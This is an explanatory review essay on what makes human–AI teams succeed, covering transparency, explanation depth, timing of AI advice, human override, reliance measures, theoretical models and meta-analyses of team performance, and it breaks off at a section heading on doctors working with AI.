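# What makes human–AI teams succeed: transparency, explanation depth, timing of AI intervention and human override

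## What a human–AI team is and how its success is measured

A human–AI team is one or more people and an AI system working on the same task. Examples include a radiologist and software that marks suspicious spots on chest X-rays, or a driver and a car that steers itself on the motorway. People usually set up such teams hoping they will do better than either the people or the AI would alone. In more than a hundred experiments, the teams have not done so on average. Part of the reason may be the system's design: what it shows about itself, how fully it explains its advice, when it steps in, and how a person can overrule it.

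### Who does what

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the word "team" misleads users about what a machine can do, and he prefers terms such as "supertools" that make clear that the human is in charge. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American report on AI in military operations, keeps the word but sets a fairly strict standard for it. Its chapter *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* requires that the members depend on one another and that the AI has some freedom to act on its own, so a map that a soldier relies on is not a teammate. The committee adds that calling a person and a machine a team does not make them equal in authority. Most laboratory experiments would struggle to meet this standard, because the AI in them gives an answer and then takes no further part. Experimenters use the word more loosely, for any arrangement in which a person and an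 AI work on one task.

In the most common arrangement, the AI advises and a person decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that more than 95% of the systems worked this way. In a second arrangement, the AI acts and a person supervises, as when software files clearly normal X-rays by itself and a radiologist monitors the results. In a third, the two divide the work in advance. For example, the software measures a nodule (a small spot on the lung) and the doctor decides what to do about it. Only 3 of the 106 experiments tried this kind of division, so most experimental findings about human–AI teams are about AI advice.

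Research on supervision is older and began with industrial automation. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described "levels of automation", a scale from a human who does the whole job to a computer that acts without asking anyone. Researchers also use "degree of automation" to mean how much of a task, from gathering information to acting, the machine does itself.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that high automation in process plants and flight decks leaves people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are badly placed to do either. Skills fade without practice, so an operator who has spent years watching an automatic process may handle it like a beginner when it breaks down and the job requires more skill than usual. Taking over also requires knowing what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of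 manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this. An operator who has to act quickly after an alarm doesn't have that time.

Monitoring is no easier, and Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. The task is also flawed in principle, because engineers install the computer to decide better than the operator and then ask the operator to judge whether it has decided well. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

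She argues in her paper from earlier studies and plant experience, not from an experiment of her own. Her argument applies to a radiologist who only supervises software that sorts X-rays, but less well to one who still reads every image and so keeps her skills in use.

Almost forty years later, the National Academies committee had much the same concerns. It judged that human–AI teams will outperform people or AI alone only if the people in them can understand and predict the AI, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its input, and control it in time. This is expert opinion, and the committee acknowledges that nobody has yet quantified how much each element matters.

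### The four design choices

Suppose a hospital buys software that examines each chest X-ray for nodules, and a radiologist signs the final report. The hospital and the manufacturer have to settle at least four things.

Transparency is what the system shows about its goals, state, reasoning, reliability and expected outcomes while it works. For example, the screen might show that the software has finished processing an image, that it is 70% confident, that the image is blurred, or that the software often makes mistakes on patients with scarred lungs.

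Explanation depth is how fully the system explains a particular output. At zero depth, the radiologist sees only the word "nodule". A coloured patch over the suspicious region adds a little depth, and a written account of the spot's shape, edges and growth since the last X-ray adds more.

Intervention timing is when the AI advises, warns or acts, relative to the human's own judgement and the deadline. In radiology, for example, the software can mark the image before the radiologist looks at it, wait until she has recorded her own reading, or alert her only when its result differs from hers.

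An override is a human rejecting, changing or stopping what the AI advised or was doing. Here the radiologist dismisses the mark or rewrites the finding. Having an override button is not enough to give someone real control. A NATO working group, whose account the National Academies committee uses, held that real control requires freedom to choose, the ability to affect the system, time to do so, an understanding of the situation, and some ability to predict what the system will do. If the software has already filed an X-ray as normal and nobody looks at it again, the radiologist has no opportunity to exercise the right to disagree.

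Transparency and explanation depth overlap, because the reasoning behind an output counts towards both. The National Academies use "display transparency" for a real-time view of what the system is doing and "explainability" for a look back at the logic of an action or recommendation. The committee expects explanations in fast-moving situations to help mainly later, by improving the operator's general understanding of the system. When people have time to read, as they often do in radiology, both can affect the decision at hand. The distinction blurs there, because the coloured patch on the X-ray both explains one output and shows the system's reasoning. The confidence figure provides transparency but no explanation. A researcher who adds "reasoning" to a display in an experiment changes both variables at once and cannot attribute the result to one of them.

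### Augmentation and synergy

Whether a team has succeeded depends on what one compares it with. Vaccaro and colleagues write H for the performance of the human alone, AI for that of the AI alone, and HAI for the two together. Their two yardsticks are:

- Human augmentation: HAI > H. The team does better than the human alone.
- Human–AI synergy: HAI > max(H, AI). The team does better than the human alone and the AI alone.

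When the AI is the stronger member, a team can do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In identifying birds from photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. The bird result is an example of synergy because the team outperformed both the people and the AI.

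Many studies cannot tell these two situations apart, because nobody measured the AI by itself. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 effect sizes from experiments with generative AI, and only 171 of them, under 9%, came with a measurement of the AI working alone. The rest can show augmentation and have no bearing on synergy. (On average, both of their pooled analyses found augmentation without synergy.)

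Augmentation is still the sensible measure in some settings. If the law or caution requires a doctor to sign every report, the hospital cannot use the AI alone, so it needs to know whether the doctor does better with the software than without it. Average accuracy also treats all errors as equal, but a radiologist who lowers the average slightly may well be worth keeping if they catch rare, disastrous misses.

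### A hundred X-rays

Neither measure shows why a team did well or badly. To find out, one has to split the cases by whether the AI was right. In an invented example, a radiologist and an AI assess 100 X-rays. The only question is whether each X-ray shows a nodule, so rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one. The AI is right on 80 of the X-rays, and the radiologist working alone would be right on 70.

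| | AI right (80 images) | AI wrong (20 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist accepts the advice | 72, final answer right | 15, final answer wrong |
| Radiologist overrides the advice | 8, final answer wrong | 5, final answer right |
| Rate | Correct acceptance: 72/80 = 90% | Correct rejection: 5/20 = 25% |

The correct acceptance rate is the share of right advice that the human accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the human overrides. The radiologist accepts 72 of the AI's right answers and corrects 5 of its wrong ones, so the team gets 77 right. Alone, she gets 70 right and the AI gets 80, so the team achieves augmentation without synergy. Her 13 overrides do net harm because 5 correct a wrong answer and 8 replace a right answer with a wrong one.

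The other two cells are reliance errors. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice (15 images), and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice (8 images). Some papers call them "misuse" and "disuse".

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It is one possible cause of over-reliance. It can also occur when the software marks nothing, so the radiologist does not look closely and misses a nodule. We cannot tell from the table how much of the over-reliance comes from this bias, because she may have examined some of those 15 images carefully and made the same mistake as the AI.

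To measure whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, researchers ask for the person's own answer before showing the advice. Schemmer (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built a two-part measure on this procedure, counting only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong.

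Suppose the radiologist's first answer was right on 70 images, 58 where the AI was right and 12 where it was wrong. Her first answer was wrong on the other 22 images where the AI was right, and she switched to the AI's answer on 14 of them, which gives a relative AI reliance of 14/22, or 64%. This is much lower than her 90% acceptance rate because most of the advice she accepted matched her first answer. When the AI was wrong, she kept 5 of her 12 right answers, a relative self-reliance of 42%. Of the 15 images where she accepted wrong advice, she gave up a right answer on 7 and had made the same mistake before seeing the advice on the other 8.

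This is a better measurement, but the studies that use it have two limitations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance against the correctness of the advice, and in 20 of them people decided before seeing the advice. Those 20 studies fixed intervention timing, one of the four design choices, to make this measurement. People may behave differently in a clinic where the AI's mark is on the image from the start. The participants were also mostly novices in 20 of the 22 studies.

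### Why agreement and trust are poor substitutes

The agreement rate, or how often people go along with the AI, is the simplest measure to record, but it doesn't determine how many answers the team gets right. The radiologist in the table agreed with the AI on 72 + 15 = 87 images and got 77 right. A colleague could also agree on 87 images but accept 79 of the AI's 80 right answers and only 8 of its 20 wrong ones, which would give him 91 right answers. With this AI, an agreement rate of 87% could mean anywhere from 67 to 93 right answers. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same point with a weaker AI and finds that the range is widest when the agreement rate equals the AI's accuracy. In its example, team accuracy could then be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

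Accuracy can rise because people agree with the AI more often, even if their judgement doesn't improve. Suppose someone accepts a share *r* of the advice at random, whether it is right or wrong. With the same AI, the expected accuracy is 0.8*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*), or 0.2 + 0.6*r*, which rises to 80% as *r* approaches 1. Schoeffer's *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* describes this effect. An interface that pressured the radiologist into accepting all the advice would raise her right answers from 77 to 80. A before-and-after comparison would show an improvement, although her correct rejection rate would have dropped to zero.

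In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. The researchers arranged the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two sources agreed, so agreement gave no indication of whether the advice was correct. Participants who could see that the sources agreed still followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing a conflict did not change their decisions. If success had been measured only by how often people accepted the advice, the extra information might have seemed to help.

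Two other common measures have the same weakness. The "switch fraction" is how often people who first disagreed with the AI switched to its answer, and the "weight of advice" is how far people moved a numerical estimate towards the AI's. Both measure the AI's influence but not whether that influence was for the better.

Trust ratings measure a team's success even less directly than reliance does. Trust is an attitude, usually measured by questionnaire, while reliance is a behavior. A doctor may distrust a system but use it because her hospital insists, or trust it because it tends to agree with her. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI only moderately predicted how often they followed its advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation. Following advice is also a poor guide to success, as the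 X-rays show. Participants who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report lower reliance on the AI, so high ratings may come partly from people who check less.

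## What theory predicts about explanations, timing and overrides

The radiologist with the 100 X-rays overrode the AI 13 times and got three fewer right answers than she would have by accepting all its advice. Simple algebra shows when overriding improves accuracy, but not why people reject good advice or accept bad advice. To explain that, researchers have built models in which people check advice, tire of explanations, fear contradicting a recommendation, or stop making an effort. Each model depends on an assumption that may not hold in a given workplace, and some of the models have never been tested on people.

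### When overrides pay off

Take a task with two possible answers. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *h* the person's correct acceptance rate and *r* their correct rejection rate. The team is right when the person accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice, so:

Team accuracy = *a·h* + (1 − *a*)·*r*

The AI alone scores *a*, so the team does better only if:

(1 − *a*)·*r* > *a*·(1 − *h*)

The left side is the share of cases in which the person corrects the AI, and the right side is the share in which they replace a right answer with a wrong one. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses different notation to prove the same condition, that overrides of wrong advice must outnumber overrides of right advice.

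Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the person accepts 92% of its right advice. Rejecting the other 8% adds errors in 0.80 × 0.08 = 6.4% of all cases. The AI is wrong in 20% of cases, so the person has to correct more than 6.4/20, or 32%, of its errors for the team to beat the AI alone. Now suppose a better AI is right 95% of the time, and the person still accepts 92% of its right advice. The person adds errors in 7.6% of cases, but the AI is wrong in only 5%. Even if the person corrected all of the AI's errors, the team would be right 92.4% of the time, less often than the AI alone.

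| AI accuracy | Correct rejection rate needed if the person accepts 92% of right advice | Correct acceptance rate below which no team can beat the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | above 12% | 33% |
| 70% | above 19% | 57% |
| 80% | above 32% | 75% |
| 90% | above 72% | 89% |
| 95% | impossible | 95% |

The radiologist accepted 90% of the right advice from an AI with 80% accuracy, so she needed to catch more than 40% of its errors to do better than the AI alone, but she caught only 25%. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, real people had the same problem. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%.

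A team can also beat the AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine a person who can't tell right advice from wrong. The AI is right on 7 of 10 cases, and the person accepts 7 of its 10 recommendations at random. This person outscores the AI about 18% of the time. If the AI is right on 60 of 100 cases and the person accepts 95 recommendations at random, the chance is about 31%. Synergy reported in a small experiment may therefore be due only to luck.

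Catching more of the AI's errors doesn't always make a team more accurate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared two arrangements across ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. In one, people made a choice, saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. In the other, a person and the AI answered independently, and a second person broke the tie if they disagreed. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, people who received advice rejected it 80% of the time, while tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time. The tiebreak arrangement was still more accurate overall. Tiebreakers tended to confirm the AI's correct answers, which were far more common than its errors, whereas people who had already chosen seldom switched when the AI's advice was correct.

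The formula is an accounting identity that holds for any task with two possible answers. Using it to predict the effect of an upgrade requires assuming that *h* and *r* stay the same when *a* changes, which may not hold. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied too much on accurate systems and too little on weak ones.

### More than two options

With more than two options, someone can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one. Let *s* be the share of rejected wrong advice that the person replaces with the right answer. The condition becomes:

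(1 − *a*)·*r·s* > *a*·(1 − *h*)

The right-hand side doesn't change, because rejecting a right answer still always produces a wrong one. With an AI that is right 80% of the time and a person who accepts 92% of its right advice, *s* has to exceed 32% even if the person rejects every wrong answer.

That requirement can be hard to meet. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw an AI's two candidate answers to each question. When the AI had low confidence and its answer was wrong, people who rejected its suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time. The questions were hard, so *s* might be higher in ordinary work, but a doctor who correctly doubts an AI's diagnosis still has to find the right one among many.

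Extra options also make experiments harder to interpret. When there are only two possible answers, a researcher can work out how many overrides were right from the AI's accuracy, the overall acceptance rate and the team's accuracy. With more answers, the researcher also has to look at the individual decisions.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

To raise *h* and *r* together, a person has to tell right advice from wrong. Designers often hope that explanations will help. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that checking has to take less effort than doing the task again.

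Their main example is a maze. An AI states whether there is a way through, and a person makes the final decision. If the AI only answers "yes", the person must either trust it blindly or solve the maze. If it also highlights a path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. They need to solve the maze only when the path fails. A team like this could outperform either member alone, even if the AI were less accurate than the person.

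Fok and Weld compare this with a class of problems in computer science, called NP-complete, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may require an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each connection once. The comparison also shows that a broken path proves only that the AI's explanation is wrong, since there may still be another way through the maze. If the AI answers "no", it has no path to highlight.

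Most explanations in experiments instead show which factors influenced the AI most, for example by highlighting words in a review or listing a defendant's age and previous arrests. Readers learn something about how the AI reached its answer but still don't know whether the answer is right. They may trust it more if the factors match what they expected, even when it is wrong. Fok and Weld therefore consider an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's reasoning largely irrelevant to a single decision. Faithfulness matters more to an engineer looking for faults in the system.

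Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 experimental results. In all five cases where they judged that people could use the explanation to verify the answer, the team outperformed both the human and the AI. The team did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but five successes are few, and Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking. A later fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), fits the argument. Showing raters only the evidence and search results helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

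The argument assumes that the case has a right answer that someone can establish at the time, which is often untrue. If an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend, nobody can check the prediction until much later, whatever the explanation. Fok and Weld describe verification as a spectrum, and many tasks fall somewhere in the middle. A coloured patch on an X-ray shows the radiologist where to look, so she can assess a reported nodule faster. It doesn't help her check a report that there is no nodule, because she still has to search the whole image.

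### Explanations that use up attention

Fok and Weld focus on what an explanation contains, while Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, focus on how much explanation a person can handle, and when. They propose that reading an AI's reasons makes people question their own judgement ("The AI considered factors I didn't"), which uses up working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. They expect people whose working memory is overloaded to feel less in control and eventually stop working with the AI.

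The model treats this sense of control, *A*, as a quantity that drifts up or down with some random variation. The direction of the drift depends on the current level of explanation, *I*, which runs from 0 to 5:

Drift = 0.10 − 0.05*I* − 0.01*I*²

With no explanation, the sense of control tends to grow. Above an explanation level of about 1.5, it tends to shrink, and fuller explanations make it shrink faster. A person gives up when *A* falls below a limit, which is lower for people with more working memory.

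The best policy in this model changes during a session. The system should explain as much as it can while the person feels in control and has not yet absorbed much, and stop when they are drained. Near a deadline it should explain more readily, even if this somewhat reduces the person's sense of control, because time pressure makes the information more valuable. In simulations of the model, this policy produced an average decision quality of 7.8 on the model's scale, compared with 6.4 for constant full explanation and 4.1 for none. Simulated users gave up in 96% of sessions under full explanation and in 47% under the adaptive policy.

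All of these people were simulated. Margondai and Mouloua say that the simulations "validated" five predictions, but they generated the data from the same equations that produced the predictions. The agreement shows that they did the mathematics consistently and has no bearing on how people behave. The predictions, all of them untested when the paper appeared, are:

- under heavy explanation, the average sense of control falls exponentially;
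- differences between people grow over time;
- people abandon the AI sooner when it explains more;
- people with more working memory last longer;
- the logarithm of the sense of control follows a normal distribution.

The paper reports that tests of the first four on human participants are under way. Testing the practical claim that an adaptive system would beat a fixed one would need a separate experiment. An adaptive system would also need a way to detect how drained its user is.

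The model assumes that a moderate amount of explanation is best, because its formula for decision quality rises and then falls as the level of explanation increases. With the paper's parameter values, the formula peaks at a level of about 3.5, but the paper reports the best level as 2.0, so designers can't rely on either number. The model also has no variable for whether an explanation lets someone check the answer. In the model, a highlighted path through a maze and a list of influential factors would drain a person equally at the same level, although Fok and Weld would expect only the path to be useful.

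### Fear of contradicting a recommendation

People may also follow advice because they expect more trouble if they ignore it and turn out to be wrong. A doctor who skips a test and misses an illness has made a mistake, and if software had recommended the test, she may also have to justify her decision to a lawyer. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models how this fear affects decisions.

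Suppose an unnecessary test does 1 unit of harm and a missed illness does 9. The doctor should order the test when the probability of illness is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Now suppose that missing an illness after the software recommended a test feels twice as bad to her, so she counts it as 18. She will then order the test whenever the probability is above 1/(1 + 18), or about 5%. She will therefore test a patient with a 7% chance of illness, even though the expected harm is 0.93 if she orders the test and 0.63 if she skips it.

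The recommendation therefore gives her information, which improves her estimate of the probability, but it also lowers the probability at which she is willing to act, which makes her decisions worse. In this model, correctly understood advice can be worse than no advice only if the doctor has this fear, and especially if she knows much more about the patient than the software does. The distortion matters most in difficult cases, where she can't be sure of avoiding an error whatever she does.

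McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons to expect such a fear. Institutions often investigate bad outcomes more closely when someone has departed from a recommendation. Psychologists have also found that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and here people would measure the loss against what would have happened had they followed the advice. The fear may also be lopsided, since a doctor is more likely to be sued over a missed illness than over an extra test.

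If the model is right, software should give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, which leaves the doctor free to use what she knows. It should also recommend the test less often than it would order it if it were deciding alone, because the doctor is afraid to contradict a recommendation to test. The same applies to software that shows a risk score, because the doctor may treat a high score as a recommendation. Hiding mid-range scores loses information, but those scores reveal little about what to do, and the model predicts a net gain if the hidden range is narrow enough.

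McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a system that can withhold advice can always be set up to do at least as well as the better of the human and the algorithm. The proof assumes that the absence of advice does not itself make people afraid and that they interpret it correctly. A radiologist who took a missing mark to mean "all clear" would violate the second assumption.

Some evidence supports selective advice. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) reports an online experiment in which people made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with one of several recommendation algorithms, assigned at random. The best results came from an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. People who used it outperformed both unaided people and the best algorithm working alone. The result supports designing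 advice around how people respond to it, but it doesn't show that they responded out of fear.

Their framework for that experiment assumes that a recommendation can only move people towards the recommended choice. In the fear model, people follow advice too much and never too little, so the model can't explain under-reliance, such as when the radiologist rejected eight right answers. Withholding more advice from someone like her could make things worse.

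### Who should hold authority

The models so far assume that a human makes the final decision. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, ask when an employer should want that. In their model, a worker and an AI both look for the best option. The AI finds it with a fixed probability, while the worker's chance depends on how much effort they make, which they find unpleasant. The worker may also want something different from the employer. For example, a lorry driver might prefer to go through a friend's town for lunch.

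If the AI has authority, the worker's effort matters only when the AI finds nothing, so the worker is tempted to put in less. Giving the worker authority makes effort more rewarding, because they can then choose the option they like best. The employer must weigh the extra effort against the risk that the worker will choose an option that is worse for the employer. Human authority makes sense when the worker and employer want similar things and the worker's effort depends strongly on having authority. When their interests are far enough apart, the employer does better to let the AI decide.

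A better AI can make the team worse. In the simplest version of the model, where worker and employer want the same thing, each percentage point added to the AI's chance of finding the best option lowers the worker's chance by one point. The worker always finds it without an AI, but only half the time when working with an AI that also finds it half the time. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. This example exaggerates the effect, because few workers are perfect on their own. Still, Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, or even one biased towards options that the worker dislikes, to keep the worker alert.

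The model depends on people working less when the AI makes their effort less worthwhile, so it wouldn't fit a radiologist who examines every image carefully out of professional pride. In the basic version, the AI either finds the best option or reports nothing, so it never gives confident wrong advice. The model therefore suits a self-driving lorry that hands over control at unfamiliar roadworks better than software that misreads an X-ray. The paper contains no data on how much people reduce their effort.

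### Limits set in advance

A person can also set limits on an algorithm beforehand and let it work within them. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) gives the example of a petrol station. The pricing software recommends $5.10 a gallon, but a nearby station charges $4.80, so the manager caps the price at $5.00. The final price is the lower of the software's price and the manager's cap.

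The cap matters only when the software sets a price above it. If the cap is higher than the best price, it can only help, because it brings an excessive price closer to the best one. A very high cap helps very little, however, and a cap below the best price will also cut prices that were right. This reasoning assumes that losses grow as the price moves away from the best one in either direction. It applies to prices, forecasts and doses, but not to a choice between two diagnoses.

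Chen and colleagues find that such limits usually bring no benefit when the algorithm keeps improving with more data and the human's rule doesn't. In their forecasting example, the algorithm averages past observations, so 100 times as much data makes its typical error ten times smaller. The limit must then become about ten times more accurate to still guarantee a benefit. A manager's rule of thumb is unlikely to improve that much.

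They identify three situations in which a limit can still help, however much data the algorithm has. In one, the data contain errors, and a simple rule may be less sensitive to a few bad records. In another, the software makes a wrong assumption about how customers respond to prices, and the manager can keep prices close to those that have earned the most.

In the remaining situation, the software has no data on competitors' prices. Suppose two stations have usually raised their prices together. Each lost few customers after an increase because the other had become more expensive too. Software that has only one station's records will underestimate how much customers mind paying more and recommend too high a price, and more records of the same kind won't correct the error. A manager who sees that the other station is charging less and matches its price can do better, provided that price isn't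 itself far too low.

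## What the pooled results of many experiments show

The formula for team accuracy shows when a team will beat the AI alone, but only experiments can show how often real teams do. Single experiments disagree, so researchers combine them in a meta-analysis, an average of many results that gives more weight to the more precise ones. On average, human–AI teams do better than people alone but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever is better. That average depends heavily on how good the people were compared with the AI, and it's a poor guide to how explanations, timing and overrides affect a team.

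### The average team

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers their search returned, 74 qualified. These papers described 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes, because many experiments tested several versions of a system. AutoAnalysis, a review of generative AI that Vaccaro and colleagues published in October 2026, shares almost no studies with this earlier review.

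Both reviews use Hedges' *g* to put measures as different as X-ray accuracy and essay quality on one scale. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a gap of 5 points between the averages. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

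| | 2024 review (mostly older AI) | 2026 review (generative AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Team compared with people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes behind that figure | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team compared with the better member alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind that figure | 370 | 171 |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

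The synergy figure for generative AI comes from only 54 experiments, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the eight most unusual ones. Still, it is no evidence that better AI has solved the problem. The 2024 review had given some reason to think it might, because its synergy estimate rose from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023.

The augmentation figures may be somewhat too high. In both reviews, smaller experiments tended to show larger gains over people alone, which can happen when journals prefer to publish successes. Neither review found clear evidence of this pattern for synergy.

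Individual results also varied widely. In the 2024 review, chance accounted for only about 2% of the variation in synergy, and the rest reflected real differences between experiments. On decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team outscored both of its members in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%), so synergy is fairly common even though the average is negative.

### How AI agents did the second review

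AI agents did most of the work for the 2026 review. The researchers wrote the rules in advance and supplied 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. The agents then followed citations to and from every qualifying paper, which brought in 15,495 records. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. Another, on GPT-6 Astra, read the full texts, kept 420 and extracted the scores, along with features such as whether the AI had explained its output. The agents repeat this cycle on a schedule, so the figures on the project's website will change.

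Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, in what they call a sanity check. They also had an agent running on Claude Fable 5.1, a model from a different company, recheck 30 papers per stage. The agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions. The full-text disagreements involved papers it couldn't open. It found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

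Finding no errors in 30 papers is reassuring about the averages, although as many as one paper in ten could still contain errors. It is less reassuring about the features, because deciding whether a chatbot "explained" itself takes more judgement than copying a mean from a table, and the researchers report no error rate for those decisions. They say larger, independent audits are needed.

### Who is better alone

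In the 2024 review, the relative skill of the person and the AI mattered more than any design feature. Teams did better than either member alone when the person was more skilled (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more skilled (*g* = −0.54). About two thirds of the effect sizes came from experiments in which the AI was more skilled. Weighting the two averages by their number of effect sizes gives −0.21, which is close to the overall result. The overall average might have been positive if researchers had chosen more tasks that people do better than AI.

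The experiment with hotel reviews and birds suggests why. People alone were less accurate than the AI on the reviews and more accurate on the birds. If their mistakes were independent of the AI's, at least one of the two would be right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds, so both teams had room to beat the AI's 73%. The bird team reached 90%, close to its limit, but the review team reached only 69%.

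The difference comes from who is right when the person and the AI disagree. Under the same assumption, when only one of them was right, it was the person 61% of the time for birds but only 31% for reviews. People who trusted themselves would therefore usually do well with birds and badly with reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which would widen the gap, but the experiment didn't test this.

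People still gain more from an AI that outperforms them. In the 2024 review, teams improved on people alone by 0.74 when the AI was better and by 0.40 when the person was better. The tendency was the same in the 2026 review. A hospital that must keep a doctor in charge would therefore still want the better AI, even if the doctor and AI together do slightly worse than that AI alone.

The type of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where people chose between options or gave a number, the 2024 synergy estimate was −0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it was 0.19, although with only 34 effect sizes the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work combines ideas, which people supply, with routine filling-in, which AI does well.

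Relative skill may also explain part of this difference. On creation tasks, teams beat AI alone by 1.07 but people alone by only 0.52, which suggests that people were usually better than AI at writing and art at the time. They may have lost that advantage since then. In the 2026 review, people and AI performed about equally on creation tasks, while AI was clearly better on decisions.

### Do explanations help?

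The 2024 review found no benefit from explanations. The synergy estimate was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them, and the augmentation estimate was 0.62 with them and 0.65 without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers give explanations less attention. Two years later, their review of generative AI found more augmentation when the AI explained its output (p = 0.002), though they report no such difference for synergy.

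Generative AI can give its reasons in ordinary language, which may be more useful than the highlighted words and lists of factors common in older experiments. But the newer result doesn't show that explanations caused the gain, because it compares different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways. For example, crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) benefited less from AI than other participants did. If fewer crowdworkers took part in the experiments with explanations, explanations would appear to help even if they had no effect.

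Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately, so they couldn't rule this out. They call the analysis exploratory, and they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a p-value as low as 0.002, so differences between the experiments are the greater worry.

Even a real effect on augmentation wouldn't show that people had become better at spotting errors, because accepting more advice from an AI that outperforms them also raises their scores.

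Explanations may work only when people can find out whether the AI was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) found that only 10 of the 74 studies in the 2024 review had any condition that told participants the correct answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice or feedback, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI tended to fail.

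The synergy estimate was −0.31 when people received explanations but no feedback, and 0.30 when they received both. However, the second estimate is based on 24 effect sizes, and its interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Feedback without explanations made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues also had case-by-case data from three studies, in which people learned to follow a better AI only when they had informative signals.

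This could explain why the 2024 average showed no benefit, but it is also a correlation, because none of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Many jobs also provide little feedback, or only late feedback. A radiologist may not learn for months whether a spot was cancer.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, appears more favourable to explanations. Of 34 studies that measured clinical decisions, 23 reported better diagnoses with explanations and four found no significant change in accuracy. However, counting studies this way gives a tiny gain the same weight as a large one. Some gains may also have come more from the AI's advice than from the explanation. In one of the studies, the share of correct neurosurgical diagnoses rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with the help of an AI whose output included explanations.

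### Doctors working with AI

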